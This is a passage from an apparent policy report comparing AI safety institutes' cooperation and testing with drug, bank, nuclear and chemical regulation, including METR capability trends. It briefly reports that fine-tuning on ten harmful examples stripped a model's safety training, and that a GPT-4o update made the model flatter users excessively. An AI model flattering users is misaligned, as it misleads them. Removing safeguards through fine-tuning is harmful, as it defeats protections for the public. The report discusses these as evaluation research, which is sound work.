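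Congress could create the same kind of gateway for AI, but it would not help much if it kept all the conditions that apply to the FDA. The FDA may share information about a factory inspection only if it has reason to believe that the foreign government has the authority to obtain such information itself. Britain has that authority over drug factories but not over AI developers, so a gateway with this condition would exclude AISI unless Parliament also extended that authority to AI developers.

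Article 78 of the EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU, once the two sides have agreed on how to protect it. AISI and CAISI do not regulate anyone, so it is doubtful that they would qualify. South Korea's science ministry, which enforces the country's AI law, is more likely to qualify.

#### A proposal for what to share

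In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to give the rest of the Network. When information seems useful to share, an institute would ask whether it could include a company's proprietary information, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or increase risks to national security. The institute would share the information if both answers were no, and withhold it from the Network for now if either were yes. If an answer were unclear and neither were yes, it would decide case by case.

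| Category | What it includes | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons from running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the whole Network by default |
| "Gray area" | Early research results, forecasts of risks and capabilities, detailed evaluation methods, test results once a model is on the market | Decide case by case |
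| "High trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other proprietary information, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Withhold from the Network for now, but perhaps share with trusted allies |

Detailed evaluation methods show why the middle category is difficult. They would help a new institute run its own tests, but they include techniques for getting a model to reveal dangerous abilities, which a criminal could also use. Thurnherr also points out that the amount of detail matters. An institute might share a summary of its results but withhold the full report.

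This advice is sensible for institutes that depend on developers' goodwill, but it would leave the Network without the kind of exchange that regulators value in IOSCO's memorandum. Securities regulators use the memorandum to obtain confidential records about particular firms and people, and the closest equivalents in AI fall mostly into Thurnherr's "high trust" category. The proposal also treats sharing as the institute's decision, but the terms on which an institute got access may already determine whether it can share test results and details of a model. Thurnherr recognises that the advice depends on the law. If the institutes could compel companies to provide information, they would have less need to protect a cooperative relationship. They would still have to consider national security, which a legal gateway for sharing trade secrets does not address.

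### Relying on another regulator's work

American and European inspectors sometimes used to visit the same drug factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record. The two sides had agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections but never fully carried out the agreement. They tried again with *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017), which covers inspections of manufacturing practice. In these inspections, officials check whether a factory's materials, equipment and controls can reliably produce drugs of the right quality.

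Each side first had to satisfy itself that the other's inspectors were good enough. The EU assessed the FDA as a single body. The FDA assessed the agency of each EU country separately, because national agencies have some discretion in how they apply EU law. FDA staff observed an audit of each agency, then reviewed the agency's conflict-of-interest rules, training records, procedures and sample inspection reports. Each agency needed the legal authority to inspect factories and the means to protect the public from poor-quality drugs, but it did not have to work in the same way as the FDA. The first approvals took effect in November 2017. The last agency for human medicines, Slovakia's, passed in July 2019.

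If the FDA now wants to know about a factory in France, it asks the French agency for its inspection report, which should arrive within 30 days. If the report leaves serious doubts, the FDA can ask the French agency to inspect again. The FDA relies on the facts in the report but draws its own conclusions, so the two agencies may take different action against the same factory. Each side keeps the right to send its own inspectors, though both expect to do so only in exceptional cases.

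The agreement removes some legal duties. EU law requires importers to test each batch of a medicine from outside the EU. Since July 2019 they have not had to repeat the tests on human medicines made and tested in the United States, as long as each batch arrives with the right certificate. The same exemption has applied to veterinary medicines since May 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

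The effect on American inspections is less clear-cut, because the FDA does not have to visit every factory every year. *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the FDA had about 4,200 sites to oversee in fiscal year 2019 and carried out about 1,700 inspections, choosing sites for routine visits by risk. A good French report lets the FDA send its own inspectors to a riskier site. This is valuable because the agency is short of inspectors, which is partly why it completed 36% fewer inspections in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019.

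#### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An American factory sends 40 batches of a medicine to Europe each year. Without the agreement, the importer would have to test all 40 again, and European inspectors would have to visit the factory from time to time, spending perhaps ten working days on each visit. With the agreement, the importer can skip the 40 tests, and a European official can spend a day reading the FDA's report instead of visiting. If the agreement ended, the importer would have to start testing again or break the law.

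Suppose AISI and CAISI both want to find out whether a new model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If each tests for both, assigning six people for ten working days, together they spend 120 staff-days. If AISI takes biology and CAISI takes cyberattacks, each needs 30 staff-days for its own half and perhaps five to check the other's work, so the total falls to 70. They also use less computing power, and the developer has fewer testers to support in the busy days before a release.

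This would save work, but it would not relieve anyone of a legal duty, because no law required either institute to test the model or the developer to provide it. If the arrangement broke down, the institutes could legally either go back to testing everything themselves or test less.

Dividing the work also means that nobody repeats it. If the biology team's tests miss something the model can do, the cyber team is unlikely to notice from a written report. Thurnherr warns that too little duplication could produce a research "monoculture" and recommends that several institutes scrutinise some methods. It may be worth using another 60 staff-days to repeat a new kind of test.

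#### Reliance under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide models with systemic risk to evaluate them. The AI Office may run its own evaluations but does not have to. In principle, the Office could reduce a company's compulsory work by letting it use a British test as part of its evaluation, much as importers now rely on American batch tests. But when the Office wants a company to reduce a systemic risk, it could not use a British report in place of its own evaluation, because Article 93 requires the Office to have carried out or commissioned an evaluation first.

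AISI would not qualify as a partner under the standards of the drug agreement, because it cannot inspect a developer or act against a dangerous model. The U.S. Code's *Recognition of foreign government inspections* likewise allows the FDA to make such agreements only with governments that it has found capable of inspecting to American requirements. These conditions would be too strict for exchanging test results, since a good laboratory can measure something correctly without being able to punish anyone. But a laboratory that sees only what the company provides may get an accurate result from incomplete evidence, and another institute would have to allow for that before relying on the result.

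### Turning agreed standards into rules

Under the Basel standards, a bank must hold capital worth at least 8% of its assets, adjusted for risk. The Capital Requirements Regulation makes this minimum binding in the EU. Supervisors can order a bank that falls below it to raise more capital or stop paying dividends, and in the worst case they can withdraw its licence.

Members of the Basel Committee have the legal power to adopt its standards, but they also need the political will. They adopt the standards slowly and change them along the way. In December 2017, the committee agreed the last part of its reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. The EU applied most of it from January 2025. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, but banks campaigned against it and the regulators never finalised that proposal. The committee's main response to such departures is to review members'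 rules and publish a grade. In 2014 it graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", partly because they let banks hold less capital against some derivatives, but the EU kept the exemption.

Technical standards work in a similar way. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, notes that most are voluntary but can become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, count this as part of regulatory interoperability. When several countries write the same standard into their own rules, a company that operates in all of them faces fewer conflicting demands. Fort argues that AI institutes should help write such standards because they have technical expertise and government standing, and already work with one another. The usual standards organisations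 typically revise a standard only every five years. The institutes could work faster, but policymakers would still have to put the resulting standards into law to make them binding.

#### Who could adopt a Network document?

If the Network agreed on a method for testing whether an AI agent can carry out cyberattacks, the EU could use it without new legislation. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The AI Office could say in guidance that it considers the Network's method the state of the art. A company could still use another method, but it would have to be ready to defend its choice to an authority that can fine it.

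South Korea's science minister could also include the method in the detailed safety requirements for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but Korea's low fines would make this rule weaker than Europe's.

California is not a member of the Network, but its frontier AI law may offer the most useful American way to enforce the Network's method. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate national and international standards. It also lets the attorney general seek penalties from a developer that does not follow its own framework. The law does not require developers to use the Network's method, but if a developer promised in its framework to use it, the state could enforce that promise.

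AISI and CAISI could ask for the method in their agreements with developers, and the British and American governments could require it in contracts when they buy AI systems. Both countries and most of the other members would need new laws to impose it on all developers.

A Network document could therefore affect the largest American developers through EU and California law, even if the US federal government and the UK did nothing. But it would first have to be precise enough for an official to tell whether a company had followed it. Advice to report uncertainty, for instance, would need to specify which uncertainty and how to calculate it. Members might also find it harder to agree on a document if they expected the EU to enforce it.

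### Why some regulatory networks succeed

Scholars disagree about how much networks of regulators can achieve. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala made an influential case for them in *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002), which examined securities, competition and environmental regulation. He argued that networks help large, experienced regulators export their methods. A smaller regulator receives training and advice, adopts similar rules and becomes a better partner, and each new adoption gives others more reason to follow. He saw networks mainly as a complement to treaties, because regulators who already work together can help governments negotiate and implement a treaty.

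If this argument holds for AI, British and American testing methods should spread to the smaller institutes. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, is an obvious candidate, and Thurnherr lists such software among the things to share by default. But adopting Inspect does not give an institute access to unreleased models. Securities regulators that copied American methods usually had, or could get, a law that let them use those methods on domestic firms.

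In *A New World Order* (2004), Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, distinguished networks that exchange information from those that help members enforce their laws and those that harmonise rules. She emphasised trust and reputation. Officials who meet regularly want their peers' respect, and reliable information can change what people do without the threat of punishment. On this view, the Network could be good at exchanging information but weak at enforcement. Developers have fixed flaws after hearing from AISI and CAISI, which is evidence that information can have this effect, but in those cases an institute gave the information to a company that had asked for it, not to another government.

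*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that developers, cloud providers and government agencies file plans for how they would respond to various AI emergencies, so that they would not have to learn one another's intentions during a crisis. Mengesha suggests that transparency may be enough to improve coordination substantially, without legal commitments. This is plausible for organisations that already want to coordinate. But under the proposal, a public authority would also reward good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and make companies forfeit money if they fail to act as promised. Those measures would need considerable legal authority.

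Pierre-Hugues Verdier was more sceptical in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He pointed out that regulators answer to governments and industries at home. They cooperate easily when everyone benefits from the same standard and nobody gains by departing from it. They have more trouble when the choice of standard creates winners and losers, which he called distributive conflict, or when members are tempted to break an agreement and the network cannot punish them. The fate of the 2023 American capital proposal fits this account.

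Applied to AI, Verdier's argument suggests that the Network will agree much more readily on how to describe a test than on what should follow from a bad result. A rule that delayed the release of dangerous models would burden the United States far more than Kenya, because the United States has many frontier developers. What the Network has agreed so far is general, which fits this prediction but is weak evidence for it, since young networks often start with general principles. The institutes' lack of legal power may even help them cooperate for now, because members have less to disagree about when a document isn't binding. The conflicts that Verdier describes would become more likely if the EU began to enforce the Network's methods.

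The political scientists David Bach and Abraham Newman argued in *The European Regulatory State and Global Public Policy* (2007) that a large market gives a government little international influence unless it also has regulatory capacity at home. They defined this capacity as expertise, a coherent set of institutions and the authority to impose sanctions. In their account, Europe gained influence over international financial rules as it built up this capacity.

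Bach and Newman's argument explains the three kinds of cooperation better than the others do. IOSCO checks an applicant's domestic powers before letting it sign, the FDA assesses a foreign agency before relying on its inspections, and a Basel standard has no legal force until a member adopts it. The argument can also be tested on AI. The AI Office has a large market and the power to fine, while AISI has more experience of testing frontier models but no power to penalise anyone. If Bach and Newman are right, developers should increasingly design their evaluations around the AI Office's requirements, provided that the office gains enough expertise to judge those evaluations. If developers continue to take their methods mainly from AISI, expertise matters more, and sanctions less, than the theory suggests.

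## What happens when the thing being tested keeps changing?

When the FDA relies on a French inspection report, it assumes that the factory still makes its drugs the way it did when the inspectors visited. That assumption is usually safe because a manufacturer has to report changes. An AI institute that receives another institute's test results has no such assurance. The developer may have updated the model since the test, and customers may run it with software that the testers never tried.

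### What an approval holds fixed

In the United States, the approval of a drug covers its ingredients, dose, manufacturing process, quality tests, packaging and label. The company must tell the FDA about any change beyond what the approval already allows, under eCFR's *§ 314.70 Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*. (The eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations, and an NDA is a new drug application.) Since 1985 the FDA has sorted manufacturing changes by how much they could affect a drug's safety or effectiveness:

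- The company needs approval before it sells a drug with a new formulation or a new method of sterilisation.
- If the potential for harm is moderate, the company notifies the FDA and may start selling after 30 days unless the agency objects.
- A company can make a minor change, such as replacing a machine with another of the same design, and describe it in its next annual report.

A company that expects to make the same kind of change repeatedly can agree on the tests and pass marks with the FDA in advance, and may then qualify for a lighter procedure. The EU also sorts changes, which it calls variations, by risk. It revised its rules from January 2025 to make them more efficient, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*.

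The operator of an American reactor can make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first. It assesses each change itself, keeps a written record and reports its changes to the NRC at least every two years. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* lists eight effects that require a licence amendment beforehand, such as making a known accident more than minimally more likely or making a new type of accident possible. The operator also needs an amendment to depart from the method of analysis behind the reactor's safety case. AI evaluators, by contrast, change their methods whenever they find better ones. This is right for a young science, but it can make it hard to tell whether a new score reflects a new model or a new method.

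A company can also have a standard reactor design certified before anyone orders a plant. The certificate restricts the regulator too, because eCFR's *§ 52.63 Finality of standard design certifications* lets the NRC change a certified design only through formal rulemaking and on limited grounds. Certificates lasted 15 years when the American company NuScale applied for one for its small reactor, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Accepts NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification Application*.

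#### Change control for AI in medical devices

The closest precedent for frontier models is how the FDA handles medical devices that contain AI. Makers often want to retrain these devices on new data, and a new application for every version would be slow. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) lets makers submit their planned changes along with the device.

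Suppose a company sells software that assesses photographs of skin lesions and wants to retrain it every year. It can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for these changes. The plan describes the changes and assesses their benefits and risks. It also sets out where the new images will come from, how the company will keep test images separate from training images, and what score a new version must reach. The company must compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company doesn't have to apply again before releasing a version that passes. If it releases a version that failed, selling the device is generally illegal.

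The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the device must keep its original intended use. These conditions are hard to meet for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use and whose developer often learns what a new version can do only after training it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) counts more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices authorised by early 2025. About three-quarters of them were in radiology, and none used generative AI.

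A change control plan could still work for narrow changes to a frontier model. For example, a developer that wanted to replace its filter for harmful requests could promise to rerun an agreed set of attacks and release the new filter only if it stopped at least as many as the old one. Such a plan would not be much use for a new generation of models.

### What a test of a frontier model leaves open

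A model's weights are a file, so every copy is identical, while batches of a drug differ slightly. But people use those weights as part of a larger system, and a test covers only one version of that system.

Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users found that it had begun to flatter them excessively. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. A test of GPT-4o for flattery on 24 April would have been accurate for a version that most people stopped using within days.

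The scaffold can also affect the result. In January 2026 METR, an independent American organisation that evaluates AI models, moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, the British institute's free package. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared five models on the same tasks in both. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software, probably because its scaffold and prompts suited them. The other three showed no clear difference. Institutes therefore can't apply a standard correction for the scaffold and have to check each model.

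A model may also do better if it can search the web, run code or use more computing power for each answer. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI at the standard setting, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. A criminal gang probably couldn't afford the higher setting for long, but a government could, so the right setting for a test depends on whom the evaluators are worried about.

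A developer can replace a model's safeguards without changing the model itself. This invalidates earlier tests of the safeguards, but not tests run with them switched off. Customers can also change a model through fine-tuning, which means training it further on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed most of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

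A careful record of the whole setup lets somebody repeat a test, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for a different setup. The Network's best-practice document covers recording such settings. Singapore's institute goes further in an essay that the AI Security Institute summarises, which recommends testing complete AI systems in realistic conditions and measuring how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

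Drug regulators have a partial solution to this problem. When a company changes a tablet's formulation, it can often measure how much of the drug reaches the blood. If the amount is close enough to what the old tablet delivered, the company need not repeat the trials that showed the drug works. AI evaluators have no comparable short test to show that an updated model is as safe as the one they examined. They can rerun automated tests with little effort, but they would have to repeat much of the expert work.

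Evaluators may be unable to retest an old model. In January, METR recalculated results for only 14 of the 33 models it had evaluated, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

### How fast do the models and the regulators move?

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each by how long it takes a skilled person. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail more often at long ones. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

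p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

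The following estimates for four Anthropic models come from METR and from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra works at METR.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 58 minutes to 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
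| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Opus 4.5 had been out for only weeks when the Network met in San Diego in December 2025. In January, METR enlarged its set of tasks and more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and by early March Cotra described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that too few of its tasks were still hard enough to tell the best models apart. That shortage of hard tasks is why the last interval in the table is so wide. The Network's best-practice document did not appear until July.

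By November METR had harder tasks, and public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on them. This figure is not comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, because the tasks are different. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports the 27-hour figure, estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. In the seven months between San Diego and the Network's document, this comes to 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.8. In 12 months it comes to about 10. The older regulators' projects took much longer:

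| Project | Start and finish | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network's first best-practice document | December 2025 to July 2026 | 7 | 2 |
| NRC review of NuScale's first design | December 2016 to August 2020 | 44 | 12 |
| Basel II, the second capital accord | June 1999 to June 2004 | 60 | 17 |
| ICH guideline Q12, on changes to approved drugs | September 2014 to November 2019 | 62 | 17 |

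These durations are fairly typical, and the Network was quick by comparison. The ICH also took about five years to finish its latest guideline on running clinical trials. The NRC used to allow 42 months to review a design of NuScale's general type, but an executive order of May 2025 set it an 18-month deadline for deciding on new reactors.

The calculation illustrates the difference in speed and is not a forecast. Over 44 months, the formula gives growth of about 4,800-fold, which is not a sound basis for planning. The result also depends on which years METR uses to estimate the doubling time. In January METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the years since 2019 and 131 days for those since 2023. At the slower rate, the horizon would have only about doubled while the Network was writing its document.

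METR's time horizons are less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

A more serious objection is that the tasks may not represent ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's horizon had also grown more slowly. These differences are a good reason not to treat METR's trend as a measure of how useful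 AI is in an office. They are less reassuring about cyberattacks, where success is often easy to check, because models have improved fastest on easily checked tasks.

METR's results also show weaker progress on tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. If this also holds for the institutes' work, their staff will have to keep writing the tests themselves.

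Despite fast progress in AI, the Network's advice to state the purpose of a test and record its settings should be as useful for next year's models as for this year's. Sets of tasks, scaffolds and comparisons with human performance go out of date much faster. The Network could write general guidance at its present pace if it had a quicker way to replace the tasks.

### Older regulators with changing products

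A bank's holdings change every day, so financial regulators deal with a less stable object than drug or nuclear regulators do. A capital ratio still works because the same formula applies to whatever the bank holds, even if banks measure the same risks differently.

The formula is less reliable when banks invent new products. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, covered about $0.9 trillion of debt at the end of 2001 and $62 trillion at the end of 2007, according to their trade association. The market doubled about every 12 months, while the Basel Committee took five years to write Basel II. When the financial crisis began in 2007, American banks were still applying the first accord, from 1988, which predates credit default swaps. In July 2009, the committee raised its capital requirements for some of the complicated securities that had caused heavy losses. For the best-rated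 securities built from other securitised debt, the risk weight in its standard method rose from 20% to 40%.

So supervisors can cooperate when the things they regulate keep changing, but their standards may fall dangerously far behind. Examiners can make up for some of the delay by requiring a bank to answer questions about a new product before any international rule covers it, but most AI institutes lack this power.

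Reactor designs also change more than the comparison implies. The NRC listed design changes during licensing among the main difficulties of the NuScale review. One late change delayed a stage of the review from June to July 2020, according to the NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*. By the time the certification took effect in February 2023, NuScale had applied for approval of a more powerful version, which the NRC approved in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule.

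Flu vaccine manufacturers usually replace one or more of the virus strains every year, and the FDA approves the new version without requiring a new trial to show that it prevents illness. The FDA can do this because the manufacturers keep the rest of the process the same, and regulators have decades of experience with such changes.

Financial, drug and nuclear regulators also deal with products that change, but they usually find out and have some idea of which tests to repeat. AI institutes often have neither advantage. A duty to report changes would help with the first, but institutes need better science to know when an old result still holds.

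### Should regulators approve models or oversee developers?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell consider whether governments should license frontier models. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run a minimum of experiments and the government bases its decision on whether to license the product partly or wholly on the results. They argue that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

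First, the product is hard to define, because a regulator could license the underlying model, each fine-tuned version, or each application built on it. Second, nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the possible harms, so a regulator would not know which experiments to require. Third, harm from AI may spread to people who never used the product, whereas a drug trial mainly measures effects on those who take the drug. Fourth, several organisations may share responsibility for a model, including its developer, companies that adapt it and companies that offer it to the public. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval in the future, and expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could remove some of these obstacles.

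Defining the product seems the easiest difficulty to overcome, because a regulator can draw a line even if it is somewhat arbitrary. European Commission guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. This threshold settles who is responsible, but it doesn't show whether a small change is safe. Further training on ten examples, which took a negligible amount of computing power, was enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

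The uncertainty about harms is a stronger objection. A drug company can design a trial around the disease its drug is meant to treat, but a regulator of frontier models would have to look for abilities nobody has thought of, and could not conclude much from failing to find them.

The alternative is to oversee how the developer works, by checking whether it tests its models before release, reports changes, protects the weights and acts on bad results. This could cover many versions, much as a factory inspection covers many batches of a drug. The EU partly takes this approach. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to follow a written framework for managing risk and to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. At METR's rate, horizons would roughly triple in six months, so developers also need to report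 important changes when they happen.

The FDA has tried overseeing software developers in this way. In 2017, it chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, for a trial programme called Pre-Cert. If a company proved that it developed and monitored its software well, its products would face a lighter review or none. The FDA ended the trial in 2022 and concluded that a full programme would need new legislation. An agency with strong powers over products may therefore still need new powers to oversee the companies that make them.

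An assessor also needs to see a great deal of confidential material, which makes its conclusions hard for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined from the inside how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and described what it could of the missing evidence. A foreign institute would still have to take much of the assessment on trust, whereas it could at least try to repeat an ordinary model test if it doubted the result.

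A regulator with good access may still fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. They had found many of its weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them in time. AI companies could also satisfy an assessor with good documents and committees while a model behaved badly.

Overseeing developers therefore works best alongside tests of their models. A bad result can show that a company's procedures are failing, and knowing those procedures can help an institute decide which versions to test again. Doing both is less useful for open-weight models, because anyone can change them after release without telling the developer. Evaluators would have to try the likely changes themselves before release, including fine-tuning the model to remove its safeguards.

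## How settled are the measurements the older regulators rely on?

Retesting a model after an update helps only if evaluators can tell a real change from noise in the test. Drug and chemical regulators usually know how far to trust a result and what they will do with it, but bank supervisors and nuclear regulators have to rely on some estimates that experts still dispute.

### What a mature measurement needs

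Suppose an inspector wants to know whether tap water contains too much lead. The inspector and the water company first need to agree on the quantity to measure, such as micrograms of lead per litre from a tap left unused overnight. They need a validated method, one that chemists have tested by adding known amounts of lead to clean water and confirming that the method finds them. They also need to know the method's error, so they can report 9 micrograms give or take 1. An interlaboratory comparison shows whether the result depends on who does the work.

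Finally, the inspector needs a decision rule fixed in advance, so that nobody can choose the answer after seeing the result. If the limit is 10 micrograms and the result is 9.5, give or take 1, the rule determines whether the water passes.

A field can have some of these elements and lack others. For example, it may have precise measurements of the wrong quantity, or a firm limit on something that nobody measures well.

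### Testing a generic drug

To sell a generic drug, a company generally has to show bioequivalence, which means that the drug enters the blood at about the same rate and to about the same extent from the generic as from the original. It can do this with the same kind of blood test that lets a manufacturer reformulate a tablet without new trials. About half of the generic applications that the FDA received over 12 years included a study that measured bioequivalence in people.

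The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes the standard study for an ANDA, which is an application to sell a generic drug. Healthy volunteers take a single dose of one product and later a single dose of the other, in random order. The gap between doses should be more than five half-lives, by which time only about 3% of the first dose remains in the body. After each dose, staff draw 12 to 18 blood samples and a laboratory measures the drug in them. Analysts then compare the two products' peak concentration and total exposure, measured as the area under the curve of concentration over time.

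The guidance even gives an example of a suitable meal for studies with food: two eggs fried in butter, two strips of bacon, buttered toast, hash browns and a glass of whole milk. The laboratory must also validate its method. Under the ICH's guideline M10, measurements of samples with a known concentration must usually come within 15% of the true value.

The analysts calculate the ratio of the generic's average to the original's, with a 90% confidence interval that expresses the uncertainty. The whole interval must lie between 80% and 125%. These limits look lopsided, but 0.80 is 1 divided by 1.25, so they are equally far from 1 on a logarithmic scale, where the analysts do their calculations. For an estimated ratio r, the interval is:

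exp(ln r ± h), where h ≈ t × s × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of volunteers, s measures how much the same person's results vary from one dose to the next, and t is a statistical multiplier of about 1.7 or 1.8. Suppose s is 0.25 and two studies of different sizes both estimate a ratio of 1.10:

| Volunteers | Half-width h | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | About 0.085 | 1.01 to 1.20 | Pass |
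| 14 | About 0.17 | 0.93 to 1.30 | Fail |

The generic in the smaller study may be just as good, but its maker hasn't shown that it is, and the uncertainty counts against the company. A generic whose true ratio is at or beyond one of the limits has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The rules leave companies little room to choose a convenient answer afterwards. A lower bound of 79.99% fails. A company can't drop a volunteer's data just because they look extreme. To exclude them, it needs a record, made at the time, that something went wrong, such as a mouth check that found an unswallowed tablet. It must also submit its failed studies of the same formulation.

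The limits are a convention. The FDA's draft *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022) explains that the range of 80% to 125% generally rests on a clinical judgement about which products should stay off the market. The agency also tried other rules. According to *History lessons*, a discussion on a forum for bioequivalence specialists, a rule proposed in 1978 for some antidepressants would have required at least 75% of volunteers to absorb more than 75% as much from the generic as from the original. A drug with highly variable absorption could have failed that test when compared with itself. The FDA recommended the 90% interval in 1992. In 2001 it introduced another method, individual bioequivalence, which regulators no longer use, and it replaced its 2001 guidance in May 2026.

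Regulators still disagree about drugs whose absorption varies greatly within the same person. The FDA can widen the limits for both peak concentration and total exposure, while the European Medicines Agency generally widens them only for peak concentration. A company may have to analyse the same data in two ways, but it can find out both rules before it starts.

### Accepting another country's tests

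Chemicals regulators have gone further and made accepting foreign test data a legal duty. The *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to accept one another's safety data if the tests meet agreed standards. Several other countries, including India and Brazil, have joined the system.

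Suppose a Swiss laboratory tests whether a new pesticide kills fish. It follows the OECD's guideline, exposing fish to several concentrations for 96 hours and estimating the concentration that kills half of them. Japan, Canada and India then have to accept the study, so nobody needs to repeat the test. The OECD has more than 160 such guidelines and amends them almost every year. It estimated in 2019 that the system saved governments and industry over €309 million a year.

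The duty to accept a study depends on three conditions, which the OECD lists:

- The laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice.
- A national monitoring programme has inspected the laboratory.
- The OECD has evaluated that national programme and found it satisfactory.

The OECD re-evaluates the programmes about every ten years. Switzerland's programme passed its latest evaluation, according to the Notification Authority for Chemicals' *GLP-Newsletter 2025* (2025). Other countries don't have to accept data from a country whose programme has not passed.

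Good laboratory practice covers how a study is run more than its science. It requires a written plan, one person responsible for the study, quality checks by people who did not take part, and preserved raw data, so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened. Validating a test method does not stop a laboratory from fabricating results. The United States introduced good laboratory practice rules in 1978 after a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, as LIMSWiki's *Good laboratory practice* recounts. The company, which tested products for many manufacturers, had fabricated safety data.

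The duty applies to the data, and each country can still interpret them as it chooses. *Experiences from the OECD with Hazard Assessment and Its Tools* (Carregal Romero, 2025) explains that countries have not harmonised their assessments, which must fit their own laws, though a country may choose to accept another's. The EU decided in 2004 to stop approving the weedkiller atrazine because of groundwater contamination, while American farmers still use it. Regulators can therefore share measurements without first agreeing on how much risk to accept.

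### Bank capital

The Basel minimum capital ratio is fixed at 8%, much as the limit for a generic drug is fixed, but a bank's own ratio depends on the risk weights of its assets. A loan with a weight of 20%, for example, counts for a fifth of its value. Since Basel II, many large banks have used their own models to help calculate these weights, with their supervisors' permission. The banks estimate how likely a borrower is to default and how much of the loan they would then lose, and a formula from the Basel Committee turns these estimates into a weight.

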